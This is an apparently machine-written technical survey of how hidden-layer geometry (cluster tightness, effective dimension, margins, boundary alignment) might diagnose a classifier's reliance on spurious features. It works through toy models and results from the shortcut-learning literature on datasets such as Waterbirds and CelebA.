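# Hidden-layer geometry as a test for reliance on spurious features

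## Spurious features and the measurement of hidden-layer geometry

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of an input that predicts the right label in a model's training data but not in some of the settings where people will use the model. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the literature uses the two terms largely as synonyms. The standard example is the background of a photograph. Waterbirds mostly appear near water, so a neural network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds can score well by classifying the background, but it will then misclassify a gull in a forest. The gull's bill and plumage are core features, which predict the label in every setting of interest.

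Each hidden layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Thousands of photographs then form clouds of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The clouds can be tight or loose and spread in few directions or many, and the network's decision boundary passes between them at some angle. Researchers hope to use this geometry to tell whether a network relies on a shortcut, without waiting for a setting in which the shortcut fails.

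Geometry can at most provide evidence about which features a network uses. It cannot determine which of them are spurious, because a person has to judge which features ought to matter. Using the same bird example, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that if the user wanted the decision to rest on habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. Surveys define "spurious" differently, but a person has to make this judgement under either definition. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label, while *Navigating Shortcuts* allows even a perfect correlation to be spurious. The second definition fits trained networks better, since an attribute that predicts nothing does not help a network in training.

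### Four datasets with a known shortcut

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study the problem under controlled conditions in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often against both.

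A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so the two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, which are the bias-aligned examples, where background and label agree. It has only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, which are the bias-conflicting examples. A rule that classified each bird by its background alone would get 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images right, but it would get every image in the two bias-conflicting groups wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups, would therefore be zero.

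Three other datasets recur in this literature. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, with hair colour (blond or not) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. Its spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a race or religion, which occurs in 58% of the toxic training comments and 38% of the rest, based on the group counts in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. Its spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "never" in the second sentence, and 76% of the training pairs that contain one are contradictions.

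Real networks are more accurate than the background rule but less than perfect. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, by minimising the average training loss. Its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, meaning accuracy on new data with the same mix of groups as the training data, was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. BERT, a language network, reached 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. All three networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group, so the training errors did not show how poorly the networks would do on new data from that group. The test groups become equally important only when the mix of groups changes, and for these four datasets "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means that change. Elsewhere the term covers other differences, such as new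 kinds of image or new wording.

### Representations and the flat boundary

The representation of an input $x$ is the vector $h(x)$ of $p$ activations that a hidden layer produces for it. Most work looks at the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, set out the arrangement in the form that later papers adopted. The output layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each of $C$ classes, computes a score $w_c\cdot h+b_c$ for each, and returns the class with the highest score. Two classes $c$ and $c'$ tie where

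$$(w_c-w_{c'})\cdot h+(b_c-b_{c'})=0,$$

which is the equation of a flat surface: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. The boundary may be wildly curved in the space of pixels, but the earlier layers have to do all of that bending. With only two classes a single vector $w$ and bias $b$ are enough, and the answer depends on the sign of $w\cdot h+b$. It follows that a feature can affect the answer only so far as it moves $h$ along $w$.

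### Tightness of the clusters

Two matrices describe how a set of labelled points clusters. Write $h_{i,c}$ for the representation of the $i$-th example in class $c$, $\mu_c$ for the mean of that class and $\mu_G$ for the mean of everything. The within-class and between-class covariances are

$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\operatorname{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

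The first records how far examples stray from their own class mean, the second how far the class means lie from each other. Papyan and colleagues compare the two in a single number,

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where Tr sums the diagonal entries and the dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ only in the directions where it is not zero. The name comes from neural collapse, a pattern they found in image classifiers that keep training after the training error has vanished: each class shrinks towards its mean, and NC1 falls towards zero. (On the four shortcut datasets, Hill and colleagues found, the collapse is incomplete at the usual length of training.)

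For example, suppose one-dimensional representations form two equally large classes with means $+1$ and $-1$ and a variance of 0.25 in each. The global mean is 0, so $\Sigma_W=0.25$ and $\Sigma_B=(1^2+(-1)^2)/2=1$. Dividing $\Sigma_W/\Sigma_B$ by the number of classes gives $\mathrm{NC1}=0.25/2=0.125$. Reducing the variance in each class to 0.01 lowers NC1 to 0.005.

Because of the pseudo-inverse, NC1 with two classes measures only the spread along the line that joins the class means, so it can miss spread that comes from a shortcut feature. If the points above had a second coordinate that varied widely with the background, NC1 would still be 0.125 as long as both classes had the same mean on that coordinate.

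Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, use a different index, class separation:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between two examples of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs, with each class weighted equally. If every representation is first scaled to length one and the classes are equally large, $R^2$ is the share of the total variance that lies between classes. In the small case, the same share computed on the raw numbers is $1/1.25=0.8$. High $R^2$ and low NC1 both mean tight clusters, and where the spread is the same in every direction, each can be computed from the other using $\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{p}{C}\left(\frac{1}{R^2}-1\right)$. For $p=1$, $C=2$ and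 $R^2=0.8$, this gives 0.125.

Outside that special case, different measures can lead to opposite conclusions. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) tracked NC1 and a topological measure of within-class variability through training. NC1 fell while the topological measure rose, reaching between 14 and 242 times its initial value in one late layer by the final phase of training. Both results can be true because NC1 is a ratio. If every activation is multiplied by ten, the variance within classes grows a hundredfold but NC1 does not change. A report that clusters "tightened" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the spread was compared with.

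### Dimensions, distances, angles and active units

The cloud of representations that belong to one class is its class manifold, and its effective dimension is the number of directions in which it varies appreciably. The usual formula is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the variances along its principal directions), then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

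*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio (PR) as a soft count of nonzero eigenvalues. When $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is exactly $D$. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes PR but raises the rank of the matrix to $D+1$. Three directions with variances 10, 1 and 1 give a PR of about 1.4.

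PR depends on which covariance is used. For a fully collapsed network, pooling all the classes gives a PR of $C-1$, which describes the layout of the class means but not the geometry within any class. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the formula to weight matrices as well as to activations, and the two results can differ.

Sample size is a worse trap. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the plain estimate from $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons:

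$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\right]\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

In an artificial network one can record every unit, so the $Q$ term can be dropped. Suppose two Waterbirds groups both had a true dimension of 50. The estimated dimension would be about 49 for the 3,498 landbirds on land and about 26 for the 56 waterbirds on land. A test that treated low dimension as a warning sign would flag the rare group only because it has few examples. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator that averages only over distinct inputs. Drawing the same number of examples from each group is a cruder remedy.

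Position relative to the boundary is simpler to measure. The signed distance from a representation to a two-class boundary is $(w\cdot h+b)/\lVert w\rVert$. Multiplying it by the label, coded $+1$ or $-1$, gives the margin, which is positive for a correct answer. Some papers, including Hill and colleagues', omit the division by $\lVert w\rVert$. Doubling $w$ and $b$ then doubles every margin without moving the boundary, so these margins are hard to compare across networks.

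For orientation one uses the cosine between two directions,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Boundary alignment is the angle between $w$ and the direction that encodes some feature. If the cosine is near 1 or $-1$, changes in the feature move a representation perpendicular to the boundary, and if it is 0, they move it parallel to the boundary. Whether a cosine counts as small depends on the dimension. Two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.2 in that space is far above chance.

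Last, many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The units with a non-zero output for a given input are its support. Kornblith and colleagues measure sparsity as the share of non-zero activations,

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{p}\,\#\{j: h_j(x)\neq 0\},$$

so a low share means a sparse representation. Two inputs can have the same share and no active unit in common.

### Encoded, used, failing

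People often conflate three claims about a shortcut: that the network encodes the spurious feature, that it uses the feature, and that it fails when the context changes. A toy network shows how they differ. Let each representation have two coordinates, $h=(k,s)$, with $k=+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $s=+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. The bias is zero.

The network encodes the background whatever the output layer does. Researchers usually check for this with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen representations to recover a chosen property. Here, a probe would recover $s$ without error. But if $w=(1,0)$, moving a gull from sea to forest leaves its score at 1, so the network does not use the background it encodes.

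With $w=(1,\,0.3)$, the gull scores 1.3 over water and 0.7 over land. This network uses the background but still classifies every example correctly. With $w=(1,2)$, the gull scores 3 over water and $-1$ over land. This network fails on every bias-conflicting example, yet it would be 95% accurate on data mixed like the Waterbirds training set. The cosine between $w$ and the background axis rises from 0 to 0.29 to 0.89 across the three networks, so at least in this toy example, boundary alignment tracks reliance on the background.

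It does so because the background axis is given. In practice someone has to estimate it, and the obvious method is to subtract the average representation of land photographs from that of water photographs. With two equally large classes and 95% alignment, this yields $(1.8,\,2)$ instead of $(0,2)$, because most of the water photographs show waterbirds. The first network ignores the background, yet it has a cosine of 0.67 with that estimate. Taking the difference within a single class removes the error but requires bias-conflicting examples and labels for their backgrounds.

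Reliance is the degree to which a model's predictions change when only the spurious feature changes. The direct way to measure it is to change that feature and observe the output. Hermann and colleagues did something close to this with synthetic data. They ran trained networks on a grid of 900 inputs covering combinations of a core and a shortcut feature, and compared how closely the decisions followed each. They also computed the statistically optimal amount of reliance, which was often above zero. If the core feature is noisy, as when a bird is half hidden in reeds, the background is real evidence. They therefore count only reliance beyond that of the optimal classifier as shortcut bias. Linear models showed little of this bias, while networks with a non-linear hidden layer showed more and sometimes preferred a less predictive feature because it was easier to extract from the input.

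Failure is also weak evidence of reliance. A network may do badly on waterbirds over land because it saw only 56 of them in training, or because some of the labels are wrong, a problem Hill and colleagues note in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy, the outcome most studies report, is therefore an imperfect measure of reliance.

### What a diagnostic has to do

The baseline for any geometric measurement is ID accuracy, which takes almost no effort to compute and is easy to beat on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. With a strong penalty on large weights, ordinary training reached 95.7% ID accuracy and 21.3% worst-group accuracy, while group DRO reached 96.6% and 84.6%. When both methods stopped after a single pass through the data, ordinary training had slightly higher ID accuracy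 (93.8% against 93.2%) but much lower worst-group accuracy (6.7% against 86.0%). To be useful, a diagnostic must at least distinguish the two models in each pair.

The test must also give few false alarms (flagging a network that does not rely on the shortcut) and few misses. False alarms seem the bigger danger for measures of tightness and sparsity, because so many harmless choices affect them. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine loss functions. Switching from the standard loss to squared error changed accuracy only from 77.0% to 77.2%, but raised $R^2$, a measure of tightness, from 0.349 to 0.845. The share of active units fell from 92.8% to under 25%. The study did not measure reliance on any particular shortcut, so the tighter networks may have relied on shortcuts more. But a fixed threshold on either quantity would mostly sort networks by loss function. Comparisons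 are safer between networks with the same training recipe, or within one network across contexts.

The third requirement is to state which labels the measurement needs.

| Quantity | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| NC1, class separation $R^2$ | class |
| Participation ratio | none for all inputs pooled; class for one class manifold |
| Distance to the boundary | none; class to turn it into a margin |
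| Share of active units | none |
| Cosine between $w$ and the shortcut direction | spurious feature, and class to avoid the error above |
| Worst-group accuracy, for comparison | class and spurious feature |

Checking whether any of these quantities is stable under a change of context takes, in addition, inputs from the second context.

Anyone who has both sets of labels needed for a diagnostic in the fifth row can instead measure the failure directly, as in the sixth. The diagnostic could still be useful where bias-conflicting examples are scarce, because direct measurement is then imprecise. An accuracy of 60% measured on 56 images, for example, has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Measurements that need no labels of the spurious feature are potentially the most useful, because they might expose a shortcut that nobody had thought of, and their evaluations deserve the closest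 reading. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and they warn that practitioners would normally have a skewed one. Tuning a threshold on that validation set uses knowledge of the shortcut, even if the measurement's formula doesn't include it.

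## A four-cluster model in which cluster spread tilts the boundary

The weights of the toy network above were chosen in advance. In a real network, training sets the weights, and the layout of the training data affects how much weight a shortcut gets. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse a case simple enough to solve by hand. Their network is linear, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Their data are Gaussian clusters, each with its own mean and equal variance in every direction. Examples with the shortcut form larger clusters than examples without it.

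A symmetric version has four clusters in a plane. Two sit at $+1$ and $-1$ on a shortcut axis and together hold 90% of the data. The other two sit at $+1$ and $-1$ on a core axis and hold the remaining 10%. Both clusters at $+1$ have the label $+1$, and both at $-1$ have the label $-1$. One can also treat the points as penultimate-layer representations and the network as the output layer.

### Large clusters come first

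Lim and colleagues derive the speed of learning from the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how strongly a small training step on $x'$ moves the network's output at $x$. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so the course of learning is easy to compute. The values of $K$ on all pairs of training examples form a matrix, and each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs across the training set. Under squared error, the part of the error along a pattern shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the pattern's eigenvalue, $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the training time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

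For a linear network, $K(x,x')$ is proportional to $x\cdot x'$, and each pattern is the projection of the data onto one direction. Lim and colleagues prove that the pattern's eigenvalue is the average variance within the clusters, $s$, plus a term that grows with the share of the data in clusters along that direction. In the four-cluster case, an axis with a share $p$ of the data has $\lambda=s+p$. With $s=0.01$, this gives 0.91 for the shortcut axis and 0.11 for the core axis, so the network learns the shortcut about eight times as fast as the core feature.

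### The weights after training

A head start would not matter much if both weights ended up equal. To find where they end up, take one axis, with coordinate $x$, weight $w$ and share $p$ of the data. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so each weight can minimise the average squared error on its own. The terms that involve $w$ are

$$w^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]-2w\,\mathbb{E}[xy],\qquad \mathbb{E}[x^2]=s+p,\qquad \mathbb{E}[xy]=p.$$

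The mean square of $x$ is the spread $s$, which every cluster contributes, plus $p$ from the two clusters whose means lie at distance 1 along this axis. Only those two clusters contribute to $\mathbb{E}[xy]$, because the others average zero on this axis. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w=\frac{p}{s+p}.$$

A new example with core feature $+1$ and shortcut $-1$, such as a waterbird over land, has a score equal to the core weight minus the shortcut weight. The model misclassifies it if that score is negative.

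| Variance $s$ | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Score of the new example | Learning speed, shortcut relative to core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.909 | −0.08 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.091 | −0.38 | 1.7 |

In this model, then, loose clusters tilt the boundary towards the shortcut. The cosine between the weight vector and the shortcut axis rises from 0.74 at $s=0.01$ to 0.98 at $s=1$. A diagnostic that treated tight clusters as the warning sign would rank these two networks the wrong way round. Tight clusters don't make the network ignore the shortcut, though. Even with no spread at all, the two features get equal weight and the new example lands exactly on the boundary. (Here $s$ is the spread within a cluster. NC1 measures spread within a class, and each class here contains two clusters.)

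The last column of the table shows that the shortcut's advantage in speed is largest when the clusters are tight, which is when its final advantage is smallest. With $s=0.01$, the new example scores about $-0.65$ at $\eta t=2$ and recovers to $-0.08$ only with long training. So a large eigenvalue indicates what the network learns early, but it is a poor measure of how much the network will eventually rely on the feature. Lim and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that moving a cluster's mean further from the origin raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight.

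The formula gives exactly the same weights as adding a penalty $s\,w^2$ to the squared error on clusters with no spread. Spread therefore acts like a penalty on large weights, and it most affects the feature that less data supports. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise finds that the strength of the penalty and the covariance of the data determine how much of a spurious correlation linear regression picks up. In the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a strong weight penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training, which fits this pattern, though a deep image network could show the same drop for other reasons.

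### Spread along which feature?

Each cluster in the model is centred on one feature and neutral on the other, whereas every Waterbirds photograph has both a bird and a background. This makes some reliance on the shortcut correct in the model. The new example is equally far from the nearest shortcut cluster and the nearest core cluster, but the shortcut cluster is nine times as common, so even the statistically optimal classifier would label the example $-1$, whatever the spread. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond the optimal classifier's as bias, so the negative score alone is not evidence of bias by their standard.

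A short calculation shows what happens when every example has both features. Let the core coordinate equal the label plus noise of variance $s_{\text{core}}$. Let the shortcut coordinate agree with the label in 95% of examples, again at $\pm1$, plus independent noise of variance $s_{\text{short}}$. The correlation between shortcut and label before noise is $c=0.9$, and minimising squared error gives

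$$\frac{w_{\text{short}}}{w_{\text{core}}}=\frac{c\,s_{\text{core}}}{1+s_{\text{short}}-c^2}.$$

If the core feature has no noise, the shortcut gets no weight, however much the backgrounds vary. If the core feature has noise variance 1 and the shortcut has none, the ratio is $0.9/0.19$, or almost five to one in favour of the shortcut, and the network misclassifies the typical waterbird over land. Swapping the two variances leaves the total noise unchanged but reduces the shortcut's weight to zero. With variance 1 on both features, the ratio is 0.76, so the boundary tilts but the core feature still has more weight. Spread along the core feature matters most, and a measurement that sums spread over all directions cannot isolate it.

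*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible result for a two-layer non-linear network early in training. It gives each feature a noise-to-signal ratio, which is the feature's standard deviation divided by its length. When bias-conflicting examples are rare, the core feature's contribution to the output is at most roughly proportional to the shortcut's ratio divided by the core feature's. The network can therefore come to rely mostly on the shortcut when the data varies very little along the shortcut's direction.

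### Checks on non-linear networks

Lim and colleagues tested the four-cluster prediction on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units trained on two-dimensional data. With small variance, the boundary stayed in place when they changed the share of data on the shortcut axis. With large variance, it tilted towards the larger clusters. This is the most direct evidence for the effect of spread, but it consists of plotted boundaries in a setting close to the one they had solved.

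They then trained ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and CelebA. Here they measured "availability", a term they take from Hermann and colleagues and redefine as the alignment between a labelling of the images and the leading eigenvectors of the network's own NTK. For a vector $g$ of labels and a kernel matrix $K$ it is

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

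where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. They compared the true labels with a "shortcut label" that they built from the network's test predictions. The Waterbirds network called 93% of waterbirds on water waterbirds, but only 47% of waterbirds on land. The shortcut label therefore counts a bird as a waterbird only if it is also on water. Its availability was higher than that of the true label, by about 0.015 to 0.018 on Waterbirds depending on the loss function.

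This is weak support. The two labellings differ only on waterbirds over land, which make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a random sample of 500 images, the number used for the kernel, would contain about six. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the reported variation over five runs ($\pm0.045$) was larger than the difference. The shortcut label also matched the test predictions only slightly better than the true label did (about 83% against 82%), and Lim and colleagues had designed it to match them. Most importantly, they did not vary or measure the spread of clusters in ResNet-18, so the experiment is evidence about which labels a network learns easily, and the claim about spread remains untested on images.

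Availability correctly identified the feature the network relied on more in one of their further experiments, but not in another. On photographs of cats and dogs with fur colour as the shortcut, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied more on colour, and the colour-based label had the higher availability early and late in training. A pretrained ResNet-18 relied more on the animal, and the true label had the higher availability. But when they shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained from scratch, the background label had lower availability than the true label, even though the network's test predictions followed the background more closely. The network had first learned to classify every bird as a landbird, since most of them are, and this other shortcut kept the measurement from detecting the reliance on background.

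### The max-margin account

In an older explanation, the cause is the training loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, so gradient descent never quite stops. When a linear classifier can separate the data, its boundary slowly approaches the max-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the closest training points.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a dataset in which every example lies exactly at one of four points. The core coordinate is $\pm1$ and always equals the label, while the shortcut coordinate usually matches the label. The max-margin boundary for this dataset does not depend on the shortcut, however strong the correlation. Real data must therefore have some further property that makes networks rely on shortcuts, and Nagarajan et al. identify two.

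Geometric skew comes from the variety of real examples. On handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples, probably because a bigger sample contains more hard cases. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. It can separate everything by core features, which takes weights of length $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, or use the shortcut for the many bias-aligned examples and core features for the few others, which alone need only $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$. Writing $r=\lVert w_{\min}\rVert/\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, they prove for a shortcut coded $\pm1$ that

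$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\; w_{\text{short}}\;\le\;\frac1r-1.$$

If $r=0.04$, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the shortcut then reduces the margin of a bias-aligned example by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

Statistical skew arises even on the four exact points, where the clusters have no spread. The first training steps increase the shortcut weight in proportion to the shortcut's correlation with the label. Later steps undo this, but by then the gradients are so small that the shortcut's relative weight decays only as $1/\ln t$. To isolate the effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took image datasets in which the shortcut was uninformative and duplicated the bias-aligned images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, yet networks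 trained on the enlarged sets were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. Two datasets with identical clouds of points could therefore produce different degrees of reliance on the shortcut.

The max-margin boundary depends on the tails of the clusters, whereas a squared-error fit depends on their variance, so two clusters with the same variance could still lead to different max-margin boundaries. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) shows that the tails of the distribution strongly affect a linear classifier's worst-group accuracy. When the tails are heavy, discarding data until the groups are equal in size restores the symmetry of the boundary.

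Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, describe a task with 300 input coordinates. One, the core coordinate, equals the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large and agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. The rest are noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but scored below 40% on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the noise in the others. Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier with the same margin on every training example would use only the core coordinate, provided there are more examples than coordinates. They therefore propose "margin control", a family of losses that discourages overly large margins.

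Lim and colleagues reply that the tilt can survive margin control. One version adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}f(x)^2$ on the output $f(x)$ to the cross-entropy loss. (This $\lambda$ is a penalty strength, not an eigenvalue.) When $\lambda$ is large, outputs stay near zero, where cross-entropy is almost a straight line, $\log 2-\tfrac12 yf$. Adding the penalty and completing the square gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(f-\frac{y}{2\lambda}\right)^2+\text{constant},$$

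which is squared error with a smaller target. All the weights shrink by the same factor, so the boundary approaches the one that squared error gives. In the four-cluster model with $s=1$, it would still favour the shortcut by 5.2 to 1. Their two-dimensional ReLU network behaved as predicted, with the cross-entropy boundary moving to the squared-error boundary at $\lambda=1$.

The two theorems do not conflict, because Puli and colleagues assume a core feature without noise. Setting $s_{\text{core}}=0$ in the calculation above also removes all weight from the shortcut. When the core feature is noisy, equal margins are generally impossible and some tilt remains. The evidence on real data is mixed. Puli and colleagues report that margin control reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks, while Lim and colleagues found nearly the same test accuracy on Waterbirds with and without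 it. Their comparison used average accuracy at a single penalty strength, which is a poor test of whether the rare groups improved.

### A core feature that is harder to compute

So far, a linear classifier could use either feature, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a core feature that it cannot use. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, so it is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they match. The third value is the shortcut, which differs from the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining values are noise. The network has one layer of ReLU units and trains on fresh batches of data.

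They prove that if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, the network relies on the shortcut. After about as much training as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones. The shortcut weights grow exponentially almost from the start, while the core weights start with a much smaller gradient. Once the bias-aligned examples have large margins, they produce almost no gradient, and since they make up nearly all the data, the core weights stall.

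During this stage, the margins cluster tightly around a positive value for bias-aligned examples and a negative value for bias-conflicting ones. The scores therefore form tight clusters when reliance on the shortcut is complete, which is the reverse of the ranking in the four-cluster model.

If $\lambda$ stays constant as $d$ grows, the network may recover. In simulations with $d=100$ and a large enough $\lambda$, some hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not fully prove this case, but in an idealised model of one unit, the core weight grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This is 0.40 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.09 for $\lambda=0.01$, so making conflicts ten times rarer slows the recovery about fourfold. Measurements of such a network therefore depend heavily on when they are taken during training.

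### Exchanging the names

The four-cluster model also shows why representations and class labels alone cannot determine which feature is spurious. This argument comes from the model, not from the literature. Suppose we keep every point, label and weight, and swap only the names of the two axes. The axis with 90% of the data is now the core feature, and the axis with 10% is the spurious one. The spread of the clusters, NC1, the effective dimension, the margins and the direction of the boundary don't change, because none of them depends on the names. With $s=1$, the boundary still favours the large clusters by 5.2 to 1, but this is now desirable. A formula that takes only these quantities as input therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

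The argument doesn't apply to a measurement that uses additional information, for example labels for the background, data from a second context, or an assumption that networks learn shortcuts first. Researchers can also still compare networks on a single dataset, because someone has already decided which feature is spurious there. However, a geometric quantity might track worst-group accuracy well across those networks and have the opposite relationship to it on a dataset where the easy feature is the core one.

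Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a closely related result about data, that the joint distribution of inputs and labels, pooled over contexts, does not determine which features are stable across contexts. They illustrate it with two sets of coloured digits. In both training sets the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time, but shape is the core feature in one and colour in the other. Ordinary training reached about 86% training accuracy on both. On test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was 14.5% where shape was core and 80.1% where colour was. A method that infers the contexts from an ordinarily trained network scored 67.2% where shape was core and 17.8% where colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which must be given the true division of the training data into contexts, scored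 66.4% and 84.7%.

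## Class collapse and last-layer retraining on biased datasets

On a dataset with a known shortcut, either loose or tight class clusters could indicate that a network relies on the shortcut. A network that relies on the background might fail to bring all waterbirds together, because it represents those over land differently. Or it might cluster them too tightly, around a point that suits the many waterbirds over water but not the few over land. Researchers have proposed both ideas, but neither has worked as a general test.

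### Collapse on biased images

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, tracked neural collapse on image datasets with a built-in shortcut. NC1 measures only one part of the collapse. In a full collapse, the class means also move into a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF), an arrangement of equally long vectors with the widest possible equal angles between them. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, so three class means point 120 degrees apart. NC2 measures how far the output layer's weight vectors are from this arrangement, and NC3 measures how far they are from lining up with the class means. All three metrics are zero in a complete collapse.

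The main comparison trained two copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, for 500 epochs (passes through the data) each. One trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and the other on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where 95% of the images in each class share one type of corruption, such as blur or frost. On CIFAR-10, all three metrics converged to zero. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, training had two stages. For about 60 epochs, accuracy on bias-aligned images rose quickly and the metrics fell fast. In the second stage, the network eventually fitted the bias-conflicting images too, but its test accuracy on such images stayed low and the metrics stopped falling. Wang and colleagues conclude that the second stage is merely overfitting. *FairDropout* (2025) likewise reports a large gap between training and test accuracy for minority groups in CelebA.

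The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains the first stage. For the weight vector $w_k$ of class $k$ it is

$$-\sum_{i\in k}\bigl(1-p_k(h_i)\bigr)\,h_i+\sum_{j\notin k}p_k(h_j)\,h_j,$$

where $p_k(h)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. A training step moves $w_k$ against this gradient, so towards the representations of its own class and away from the others. At the start all the probabilities are similar, and the bias-aligned images outweigh the rest 19 to 1. They lose that advantage only when their average error, $1-p_k$, has shrunk to a nineteenth of the error on the bias-conflicting images. By then, Wang and colleagues argue, the arrangement is stable and there are too few conflicting images to change it.

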